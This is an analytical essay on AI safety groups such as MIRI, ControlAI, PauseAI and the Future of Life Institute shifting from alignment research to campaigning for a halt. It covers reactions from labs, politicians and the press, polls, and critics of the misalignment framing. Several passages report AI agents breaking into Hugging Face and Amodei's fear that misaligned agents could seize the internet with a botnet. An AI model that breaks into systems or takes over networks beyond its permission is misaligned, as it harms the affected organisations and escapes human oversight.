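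Suppose ControlAI is right that funding it would add 10 percentage points to the chance of a halt. A pessimist who gives humanity a 5% chance of a good outcome without a halt and 50% with one would then expect the money to raise the chance of a good outcome by 4.5 points. To do as well with the same money, alignment research would have to raise the 5% to nearly 10%. That would be a very good result for research, so the pessimist should fund ControlAI. But if the money would add only 0.5 points to the chance of a halt, research needs to add only about a quarter of a point to do as well. Donors who agree about the danger can therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about ControlAI's 10%.

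### The Future of Life Institute

Unlike MIRI, the Future of Life Institute mainly paid other people to do research. Tallinn and others founded it in 2014. In its first open letter, in January 2015, it called for more research on making AI safe and beneficial. Later that year it gave 37 research teams about $7 million, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk. In 2021 it announced another $25 million for grants and fellowships, with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

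Its pause letter followed in 2023 and its statement against superintelligence in October 2025. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, among the statement's signatories. Another signatory, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, did not see it as a call for a halt and described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

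By September 2026 the institute wanted much more specific laws. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, asked every country to license advanced AI, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt work on the most dangerous abilities, above all AI that improves itself. The institute has more than 35 full-time staff.

The institute has far more money than the other campaigners. In 2021 Buterin gave it cryptocurrency that it valued at about $665 million, more than 80 times MIRI's 2026 budget. It only partly fits the turn from research to campaigning, because it added campaigning while continuing to fund technical work. It was among the first backers of LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio started in 2025 to design safer AI systems.

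### Researchers who became campaigners

Counting only people who did or led alignment or safety research and now mainly campaign for a stop leaves four clear cases:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.
- Connor Leahy, who ran the alignment company Conjecture and now heads ControlAI's American division, according to the Wired report that Ji quotes.
- Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who has suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI UK, as Formosa Deportiva reports.

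There are surely others who are less well known, but the list is short even among the movement's leaders, and several people who seem to belong on it don't. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes the hunger striker Michaël Trazzi as a former AI researcher, a much broader category than alignment researcher. Andrea Miotti and Maxime Fournes didn't come from alignment research. Coxon left Anthropic to warn the public, but resigning and writing a widely read post is not the same as taking up a new career.

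When MIRI turned to campaigning, most of its alignment researchers, including many who had built its reputation, did not become campaigners. Scott Garrabrant's team left to continue its research.

People can also support a government-imposed halt without changing jobs. Bengio signed the call for a prohibition while running LawZero, and a safety researcher at OpenAI endorsed the Sanders bill. Counting career changes therefore understates how many researchers want governments to step in.

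### What surveys say about slowing down

The best-known large survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, covered AI researchers in general, most of whom don't work on safety. Its 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. When asked what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 27% the current speed, and 38% faster. Only about 5% chose "much slower", the option closest to a pause.

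The survey respondents answered in late 2023, before AI agents broke into anyone's systems, and the question didn't mention a halt or a treaty. Safety researchers would probably prefer slower progress than this group did, since many chose their work because they were worried about AI. But the survey can't show how many of them would support MIRI's treaty, or even a six-month pause.

The 2026 letter from frontier-lab employees is more recent, but it isn't a survey. More than 1,300 people signed it, which is more than McAleese's estimate for the whole safety field. Many of them must therefore do other work. Some signatories may think a halt goes too far, while others may want one but think a call for slower development is the most their colleagues will sign.

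The table gives the latest staff and spending figures for the main groups. MIRI's total staff and ControlAI's budget are the rough estimates made above.

| Group | Former work | Present demand | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Alignment research | Worldwide halt until people know how to build superintelligence safely | About 30, including 7 in communications | $7.1 million in 2025; $8 million projected for 2026 |
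| ControlAI | None; its founder worked on policy at an alignment company | International ban on superintelligence | Fewer than 15 in 2025 | Perhaps $2 million to $5 million |
| PauseAI | None | Treaty to pause the most powerful general AI | A small paid team and many volunteers | Under $200,000 on average since 2023 |
| Future of Life Institute | Grants for safety research, which continue | Ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 35 | Has drawn on a 2021 gift worth about $665 million |

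## How researchers, companies, governments and the press responded

Other AI safety researchers, many of whom had learned about alignment from MIRI, were the first to react when MIRI announced in January 2024 that research would no longer be its top priority. Company leaders and politicians mostly reacted in 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. By then they were responding to ControlAI, PauseAI and members of Congress as well as MIRI.

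### AI safety researchers

Many readers congratulated MIRI. One admired the humility it must have taken for a famous alignment institute to put policy ahead of its own research. But one commenter under MIRI's announcement thought that by "giving up" it had badly demoralized young people who might have solved the problem. Another reader replied that demoralizing them was a good thing to do if the solutions really were out of reach, and that people should do what they think will work instead of tricking others into trying something hopeless. That reader also found the news demoralizing but planned to keep working.

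Stephen McAleese estimates that the technical AI safety field doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, so if MIRI's announcement put people off, the effect was too small to show in the total. The announcement may still have discouraged a few people with unusual ideas, which a headcount wouldn't reveal.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, criticized it even though he thought AI was dangerous enough to justify something like a pause. He had already warned that MIRI would lose its credibility if alignment research seemed to make progress. He added that if MIRI campaigned on a large scale with an overconfident claim, everyone calling for a pause could end up "tainted by association".

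Dai suggested other messages, for example that people aren't wise enough for godlike power even if alignment succeeds. Someone answering for MIRI thought this was a risky thing to tell governments. A leader who fears that bad people will control a superintelligence must believe that it can be controlled, and may decide to build it first, while a leader who believes that nobody can control it has much less reason to race. So MIRI had a tactical reason to emphasize misalignment, besides thinking the risk was real.

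The same person pointed out that policymakers can easily check some of MIRI's milder claims, such as that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it. MIRI could make much of its case without the claim Dai doubted, that a solution is probably generations away. But it then chose a much stronger claim as the title of its 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Some critics treated MIRI as the voice of the whole field. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to answer people who said their startup, Mechanize, would destroy the world. They found no single text that AI safety researchers agree on, so they replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They chose it because they saw Yudkowsky as the community's central figure. Readers they convince might also dismiss Paul Christiano, whose fears rest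 largely on how current models behave in tests.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, thought the book overstated the danger and relied too much on one remedy. According to the discussion in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% to 40%, and wants people to try the many technical and political measures that would each help a little. The model used earlier can be applied to both ends of that range, assuming a halt would remove all the danger. If the risk is 40%, campaigning would have to raise the chance of a halt about 2.5 times as much as research raises the chance of a good outcome. If the risk is 1%, it would have to raise it 98 times as much.

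Christiano thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50%. He says the world should probably slow AI development now, until it has the security and governance to slow it more sharply later. But he also explained in his 2026 lectures why shutting everything down is harder than it sounds, and he still leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on a backup plan in case today's methods fail.

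During MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025, a potential donor asked for a list of recent results and what they had cost. A MIRI employee replied that the institute tries odd projects that each have a small chance of success, and mainly seeks donors who don't need a justification for each one. Asked which projects had been big successes, the employee named Agent Foundations and the book, and admitted that MIRI's last big research push had produced essentially nothing.

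The reader objected that other groups with equally varied projects still answer such questions. This is fair, and campaigning makes the objection harder to meet, because donors could at least read MIRI's published theorems, or ask a mathematician to, but they can't sit in on its conversations with members of Congress.

### AI companies and the idea of pacing

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

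Fortune (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The next day, thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the statement. The signatories wanted the means to slow down in case it became necessary, much as MIRI wants an off switch, but signing did not commit them to stop training new models.

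Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". He told a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself against the new capabilities. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to prisoners who would all be better off cooperating but are each tempted not to.

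#### Amodei's September essay

Amodei (2026) went further on September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, he thought a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

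His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, nearly the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
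3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Amodei made clear that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

He also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he argued, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considered today's models worth studying and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about alignment research but a weaker one about politics, because governments didn't need better models to learn how to count chips or inspect data centers, and they could have used those three years to prepare for a slowdown.

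Dario Amodei's rivals quickly backed his call for a slower AI race. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that after this, nobody could easily dismiss calls for restraint as coming from outside the industry.

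In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, wrote that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He proposed banning superintelligence everywhere while leaving most AI development alone. After world leaders discussed the subject at the UN, Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed calls for pacing but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

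Even a short delay would give Miotti more time to persuade governments, but if alignment takes decades, an extra year or two would leave most of the danger in place. Amodei and Miotti disagree about pacing largely because they disagree about how close a solution is.

#### The November proposals

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market, Amodei published five principles for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called them an early outline:

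- Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, examine models, and the government can block dangerous ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company.
- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. One version would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
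- Companies meet safety thresholds before they make their models more capable.

These principles would give governments real power over AI companies, including the power to stop a particular model. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

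Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, first compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometers an hour instead of 90, when the sensible thing is to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that AI needs six more generations to become dangerously capable once it starts improving itself. On that assumption, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Anthropic presents the wait as an experiment and a first small step, so it may lengthen the wait. The Bulgarian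 news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models that autumn, including two from Anthropic in November.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised a more constructive objection in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. This plan answers Amodei's worry about authoritarian states better than an unconditional halt does, though China might use the negotiations to catch up.

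His colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield doubted that anyone can judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers. They feared that companies would keep taking the same risks "but now with a stamp of approval". The same objection applies to any licensing scheme that campaigners might accept as a compromise.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of the essay but didn't trust Anthropic to follow it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggested testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it. Amodei says passing his principles into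 law will be one of his top priorities, so people should soon be able to judge whether Anthropic follows them.

Amodei has long defended building AI at Anthropic by saying that a careful company can lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that rivals also copy its speed. thezvi argues that racing on both safety and speed is a bad tradeoff if the safest company's standards are still too low.

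Other critics asked why companies should control their own slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, RedState reports. In his view they already set the pace and don't need regulators or an antitrust exemption to slow down. He also expects customers and lawsuits to punish companies whose models misbehave. That works when a model damages a client's files, but no court could repair the damage from an AI takeover.

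### Presidents and legislators

Donald Trump rejected the slowdown almost immediately. Axios reported that by September 14 he had said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Alberto also quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On September 29 Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same day he signed the White House accord with six technology companies, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is not legally binding. He seems to accept internal controls and some outside auditing as long as nobody has to slow down.

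Vice President J. D. Vance may be more sympathetic. Miotti, a campaigner who would like Vance's support, quotes him telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But Vance hasn't endorsed either ban bill, and his remark applies only to companies that are building "Frankenstein", which every AI company would deny doing. Anthropic says it would stop if it thought it could not build AI safely.

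Chinese officials were hostile too, but for a different reason. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. The US and China nevertheless set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents after Xi's visit to Washington in September.

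Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a diplomatic forum on AI safety, thinks small steps can lead to binding rules. In *AI race needs a brake pedal*, published in The Korea Times, he recalls that the Vienna Convention of 1985 gave countries common definitions and a place to compare data, but set no limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Seven weeks later researchers reported the hole in the ozone layer, and within two years governments had agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. MIRI makes a similar case for having a treaty ready before a disaster. However, replacing a few chemicals was much easier than giving up superintelligence would be, and no country expected those chemicals to give it a military advantage.

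In Congress, calls for a halt have come mainly from the left. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by calling for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Greg Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by saying that "laws are better" than blog posts.

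Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which gives the bill from Sanders and Casar a better chance of a hearing. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and many Democrats may prefer something closer to Amodei's principles.

British ministers would not back Alex Sobel's bill either. But The Jakarta Post argues that the bill's fate matters less than the shift toward treating AI as a matter of national security. Once politicians see AI that way, they become more willing to impose rules that cost money, and companies have to deal with defense officials as well as technology ministries.

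### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's post reached far more people than MIRI's book, partly because he had worked at one of the companies he was warning about. The post described what people in the industry think could happen. The Indian Express reported that he himself put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. He probably gave up a great deal of money, since investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion two months later. That makes his sincerity hard to doubt, though he could still be wrong about the odds. The Indian Express added that Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk posed by misbehaving models from "very low" to "low" in August.

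Some people suspected that the resignation was part of a publicity campaign, because Amodei's essay followed within days and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic arranged the resignation, which would have been an odd way to attract investors. Alberto thinks it doesn't matter, since the resignation made the subject mainstream either way, but it would matter to anyone using the episode to judge how worried AI researchers are.

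Coxon's resignation also intensified an argument among people who agree about the danger. Scott Alexander objects to campaigning for one-sided stops, which he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), and also to the idea that every worried employee, including those who do alignment work, has a duty to quit. thezvi replies that resigning from a major company while raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's resignation supports that reply as far as publicity goes. But the tenth resignation will probably get much less attention than the first, and each one may remove someone careful from the company.

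### How the press treated the campaign

Even journalists who took the campaigners seriously tended to write about their personalities. The New York Times' *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom* (2025), published just before the book, begins with Yudkowsky telling the reporter that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. It likens Yudkowsky to a doomsday preacher and describes him at length, but explains little about why training produces goals nobody chose.

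Clara Collier, one of the book's better informed reviewers, criticized its argument. She wrote that MIRI's core story had not changed since 2008, although modern AI learns from huge amounts of human writing and works nothing like the systems Yudkowsky imagined then. A MIRI employee answered that the argument had never depended on the method. Any system capable enough to do what people want from superintelligence would be very hard to make safe, the employee said, and the problem is worse if engineers can't understand how the system works. The reply is coherent, but if the argument doesn't depend on how AI works, new evidence about how AI works can hardly count against it. The founders of Mechanize made much the same complaint in their title.

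#### The charge that a donor benefits

In September 2026 conservative writers claimed that the bills to ban superintelligence secretly serve Anthropic. RedState took the story from an article by Sayer Ji. Ji has since corrected an error about the American bill, but the links otherwise appear to be real, because Jaan Tallinn has put money into both ControlAI and Anthropic.

It is much harder to see how Anthropic would gain from a pause. The American bill would stop it from training or releasing new advanced models, and Amodei opposes a pause. Tallinn's stake would probably lose much of its value, because investors paid for Anthropic's expected growth and a pause would take most of that away. The best argument for the charge is that Anthropic is ahead and could keep selling its existing models while smaller rivals couldn't catch up. Tallinn more likely supports ControlAI because he is afraid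 of AI, as he has said for years.

RedState also notes that Anthropic's employees are the second-largest source of donations to Representative Ted Lieu, at $49,000. Lieu wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, which is far milder than a ban.

Another version of the charge targets Amodei's own proposals and is harder to answer. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that his outside evaluators would come from a movement tied to Anthropic by money, friendship and marriage. Some of these ties are real, such as those of Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Sacks similarly says that METR is not independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. A government could address much of this by choosing the evaluators itself and publishing their interests, which Amodei's second principle would allow.

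According to Hot Air, Anthropic wants regulation that it can control, while Bullock thinks it wants as little oversight as possible. They can't both be entirely right, but each could be partly right if Anthropic supported a weak federal law that blocked stronger state laws, which is roughly how Bullock describes the October draft.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

When the pause letter appeared in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others who study AI's effects on society objected that it ignored how people were already misusing AI and concentrated on hypothetical threats. They worried that politicians would focus on imaginary machines while companies exploited workers and copied people's writing without permission.

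Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people, participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present problems or about its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned people more throughout. So the warnings don't seem to distract the public. The experiments can't show whether they distract lawmakers, who have limited time for AI bills.

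The campaigners have partly answered the objection by talking about jobs, privacy and deepfakes as well as extinction. Critics could fairly reply that these groups take up present harms mainly to win people over to a halt. A halt to frontier training would also leave today's models in use, including those that make fake images or screen job applicants.

### What the public says

Americans tell pollsters that they want AI companies to be more careful, but the results depend heavily on the question. YouGov, the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, Gallup and the Future of Life Institute each asked differently.

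| Pollster | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | Support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after reading that over 1,000 technology leaders had called for one | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Support for a pause on AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Gallup | 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
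| Future of Life Institute | Autumn 2025 | Several options for superhuman AI, from fast development to never building it | 64% never, or not until someone proves it safe and controllable; 5% fast development without regulation |

The first two polls took place in the same month and differ by 18 points. YouGov told respondents that technology leaders wanted a pause, which probably encouraged them to agree. The Future of Life Institute was campaigning for a ban when it published its poll, and its 64% combines people who want to wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe with people who never want it built. MIRI agrees with the first group and would call never building it an enormous tragedy.

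Gallup's poll was the only one of the four to include a trade-off in its question, and it found the most support. But that support was for rules, which Amodei also wants, and Gallup didn't ask about a halt. None of the four polls asked whether people would still want a halt if China continued developing AI.

All four polls also predate the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's post, so Americans are probably more worried now. Polls can show a senator that most voters would like AI to slow down, but not how many of them would change their vote over it.

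## Whether the turn refutes the claim that the misalignment framing favours in-house fixes

Some scholars of the AI safety movement say that people who fear misaligned AI usually propose technical work that leaves the companies in charge. How strongly MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI serve as evidence against this claim depends on exactly what the scholars mean.

### What the critics claim

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as a community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They study its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and ask how its members turned moral convictions into technical solutions and policy advice. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models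 and reads safety papers on the community's forums after work. The student then realizes the same community is shaping how companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) repeats that earlier work's conclusion that the community's proposals had converged on "a narrow set of technical solutions" and ignored other fields. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a similar complaint in a *Science* editorial, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?". They wanted researchers to study AI's risks as part of the wider society that uses it, according to *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, a summary from Lazar's lab.

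The way a problem is described can affect who gets to solve it. If the problem is a model with the wrong goals, the experts are the people who know how to change a model. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), people in the field tend to define its purpose as preventing catastrophes from future systems. A lawyer who sues over unfair hiring software also prevents harm from AI, but her work falls outside that definition, so a minister seeking advice on AI safety is less likely to call her.

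The experts also need access to the models. Less than a decade ago, a university could afford the handful of chips needed to train a language model, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, though OpenAI made the breakthroughs behind GPT in 2018. Today only a few companies can train a frontier model, so a researcher who wants to experiment on one usually needs to work for its developer or get the developer's permission.

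Alignment research also needs funding. Smart and colleagues point out that the big AI firms have their own alignment teams, and they quote a complaint that alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise". This happens because a chatbot that does what people ask is safer and also sells better. Governments fund technical work too, including a £15 million alignment program at Britain's AI Security Institute.

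Finally, officials may take a company's word that its fix works. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to open up its archives because Anthropic said its training method aligned them with human values. Nobody had independently evaluated the method.

Smart and colleagues also offer some evidence of how narrow the research is. They collected 576 later papers citing four influential ones and studied the 94 that dealt seriously with values. Most never defined values and used people's preferences instead, such as which of two answers they liked better. This is a fair criticism of the technical literature, but it is weak evidence of what people who fear misalignment want from governments, because papers that cite a training method are mostly about training. However, the four influential papers all came from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, which fits the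 critics' point about where the work happens.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, object to the assumption that superintelligence is coming. They think people who accept it stop asking which AI systems they want and who should build them, and ask only how to align the one that arrives. They cite Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article as a pessimistic example of this assumption. This is an odd example because Yudkowsky was asking governments to prevent superintelligence, which would make no sense if he thought it inevitable.

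### Three claims that need separate answers

The critics' writings contain at least three claims that are easy to confuse:

- People who describe the danger as misalignment always end up proposing in-house fixes.
- Describing the danger that way makes in-house fixes more likely.
- AI companies favor the description because it suits them.

MIRI alone refutes the claim that the misalignment framing always favours in-house fixes. Few critics would defend that claim, although the statement that the community's proposals had "converged" comes close to it. Yudkowsky had already demanded a worldwide shutdown when Ahmed and colleagues published their paper in 2024.

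#### Does the framing suit the companies?

The campaigns are weak evidence about the companies' motives, because a company can have a selfish reason to repeat what other people sincerely believe. Müller and Spielkamp argue that the reason might be that the risk of extinction never threatens the companies' profits. Either AI stays under control and the companies make money, or it escapes and money no longer matters.

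That reasoning holds only if nobody acts on the fear. The Sanders bill would stop companies from training their next models and could dissolve a company that broke the law, which would be worse for investors than almost any rule about bias or copyright. A company that expects such bills to fail can still gain from the misalignment framing, because it earns a reputation for responsibility and pays only for a safety team.

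Companies do treat misalignment as something to address in their internal rules. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Google's 2024 safety framework, in which Google says it may need to add to the framework to protect against misaligned AI. But companies also write internal rules about fraud and privacy, so they would probably write them for AI however people described the danger.

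Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a harsher accusation. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics, which they call TESCREAL, and argue that the movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything. It is of little use here because it covers both people who are racing to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it.

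Profit also cannot explain why the whole community holds its beliefs. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* notes that the community's members differ widely in how much they stand to gain from AI. In 2026, Amodei endorsed pacing but rejected a halt. Someone who liked the misalignment framing only while it demanded little of them would have done this, but so would someone who honestly believed that their company could build AI safely.

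### How many campaigners the critics should expect

Whether the framing makes in-house fixes more likely is a question about rates, so the groups that never campaigned matter as much as those that did. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of the groups that share the framing would campaign for an external stop if the critics are right, and 30% would if the framing has no effect. Suppose also that each group decides independently and that exactly three campaign.

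If there are n groups and each campaigns with probability q, the chance of exactly three campaigners is

C(n, 3) × q³ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻³

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to pick three groups out of n. Dividing the chance at q = 0.30 by the chance at q = 0.05 shows how strongly the result favors "no effect". C(n, 3) cancels, leaving

(0.30 / 0.05)³ × (0.70 / 0.95)ⁿ⁻³ = 216 × 0.737ⁿ⁻³

Each group that campaigns multiplies the odds in favor of "no effect" by six, and each group that doesn't reduces them by about a quarter, so it takes roughly 18 groups that don't campaign to offset three that do.

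| Groups sharing the framing | Chance of exactly 3 campaigners if the critics are right | Chance if the framing has no effect | What the result favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 27% | No effect, by about 25 to 1 |
| 20 | 6.0% | 7.2% | Almost nothing, 1.2 to 1 |
| 60 | 23% | 0.00014% | The critics, by more than 100,000 to 1 |

The same three campaigns can therefore be good evidence against the critics or overwhelming evidence for them, depending on how many organizations one counts. Ten might be right for well-known organizations that focus mainly on superintelligence. Sixty is probably closer if one includes company safety teams, university labs and research nonprofits, since the field employs more than a thousand people.

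#### Why nobody should trust the large odds

The groups did not decide independently. ControlAI and PauseAI both began in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT was also changing MIRI's mind, and Jaan Tallinn has supported both MIRI and ControlAI. If the three campaigns count as one decision in the ten-group case, the calculation becomes 6 × 0.737⁷, or about 0.7, and the odds shift from 25 to 1 against the critics to 1.4 to 1 in their favor.

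The other 57 groups in the sixty-group case are not independent either. Ahmed and colleagues describe a community whose members share forums and career advice. At a workshop co-hosted by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Ahmed said that the community's common ideology had made it very good at building a field. Many of the groups also depend on the same few donors. If the 57 count as ten separate decisions and the three campaigns as one, the odds for the critics fall from more than 100,000 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1.

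The rates are also guesses. Three out of sixty is exactly 5%, so the example overstates the critics' case. If only 10% of groups would campaign without any steering, three out of sixty favors the critics by less than 3 to 1, even if every group is counted separately. Demanding a worldwide halt is unusual for any organization, so 10% may be more realistic than 30%.

ControlAI and PauseAI are also in the sample because they campaign, but neither ever had to choose between alignment research and campaigning. So only MIRI faced the choice the critics discuss.

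A low rate of turning to campaigning wouldn't prove that the misalignment framing caused it. Engineers may be drawn to the idea of misalignment because it is a problem they can work on, and they would probably have preferred technical remedies anyway. Scott Garrabrant's mathematicians stayed in research when MIRI turned to campaigning, whereas Andrea Miotti, whose field was policy and who had much the same fear, went straight into campaigning. People's training seems to have mattered more than how they described the danger.

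### AI nobody controls and AI in the wrong hands

The critics also don't say what they are comparing the misalignment framing with. People can describe the danger of AI in other ways, and each makes some remedies seem more natural than others.

| Main danger | Typical in-house fix | Typical limit from outside | Does it encourage a race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Better training, testing and monitoring | A halt, or a ban on superintelligence | Only among people who think they could control the system |
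| Misuse | Refusing dangerous requests, checking who the users are | Export controls, licensing | Often, to stay ahead of the people who would misuse it |
| Corporate conduct | Codes of conduct, voluntary promises | Lawsuits, audits, labor and copyright law | No |

People who fear misalignment probably do lean towards in-house fixes more than people who blame corporate conduct. AlgorithmWatch, an example of the second group, develops ways to assess AI's effects on people's rights and investigates data centers and the conditions of workers who train AI, none of which depends on a company's engineers.

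The misalignment framing may favour in-house fixes less than the misuse framing does. Someone answering for MIRI argued that warning governments about misuse can encourage them to race. Carlsmith's two-country example illustrates how the risk of extinction can instead give them a reason not to race. It put that risk at 50% if a country wins the race, 60% if it loses and 10% if neither rushes, so each did best to hold back if the other did.

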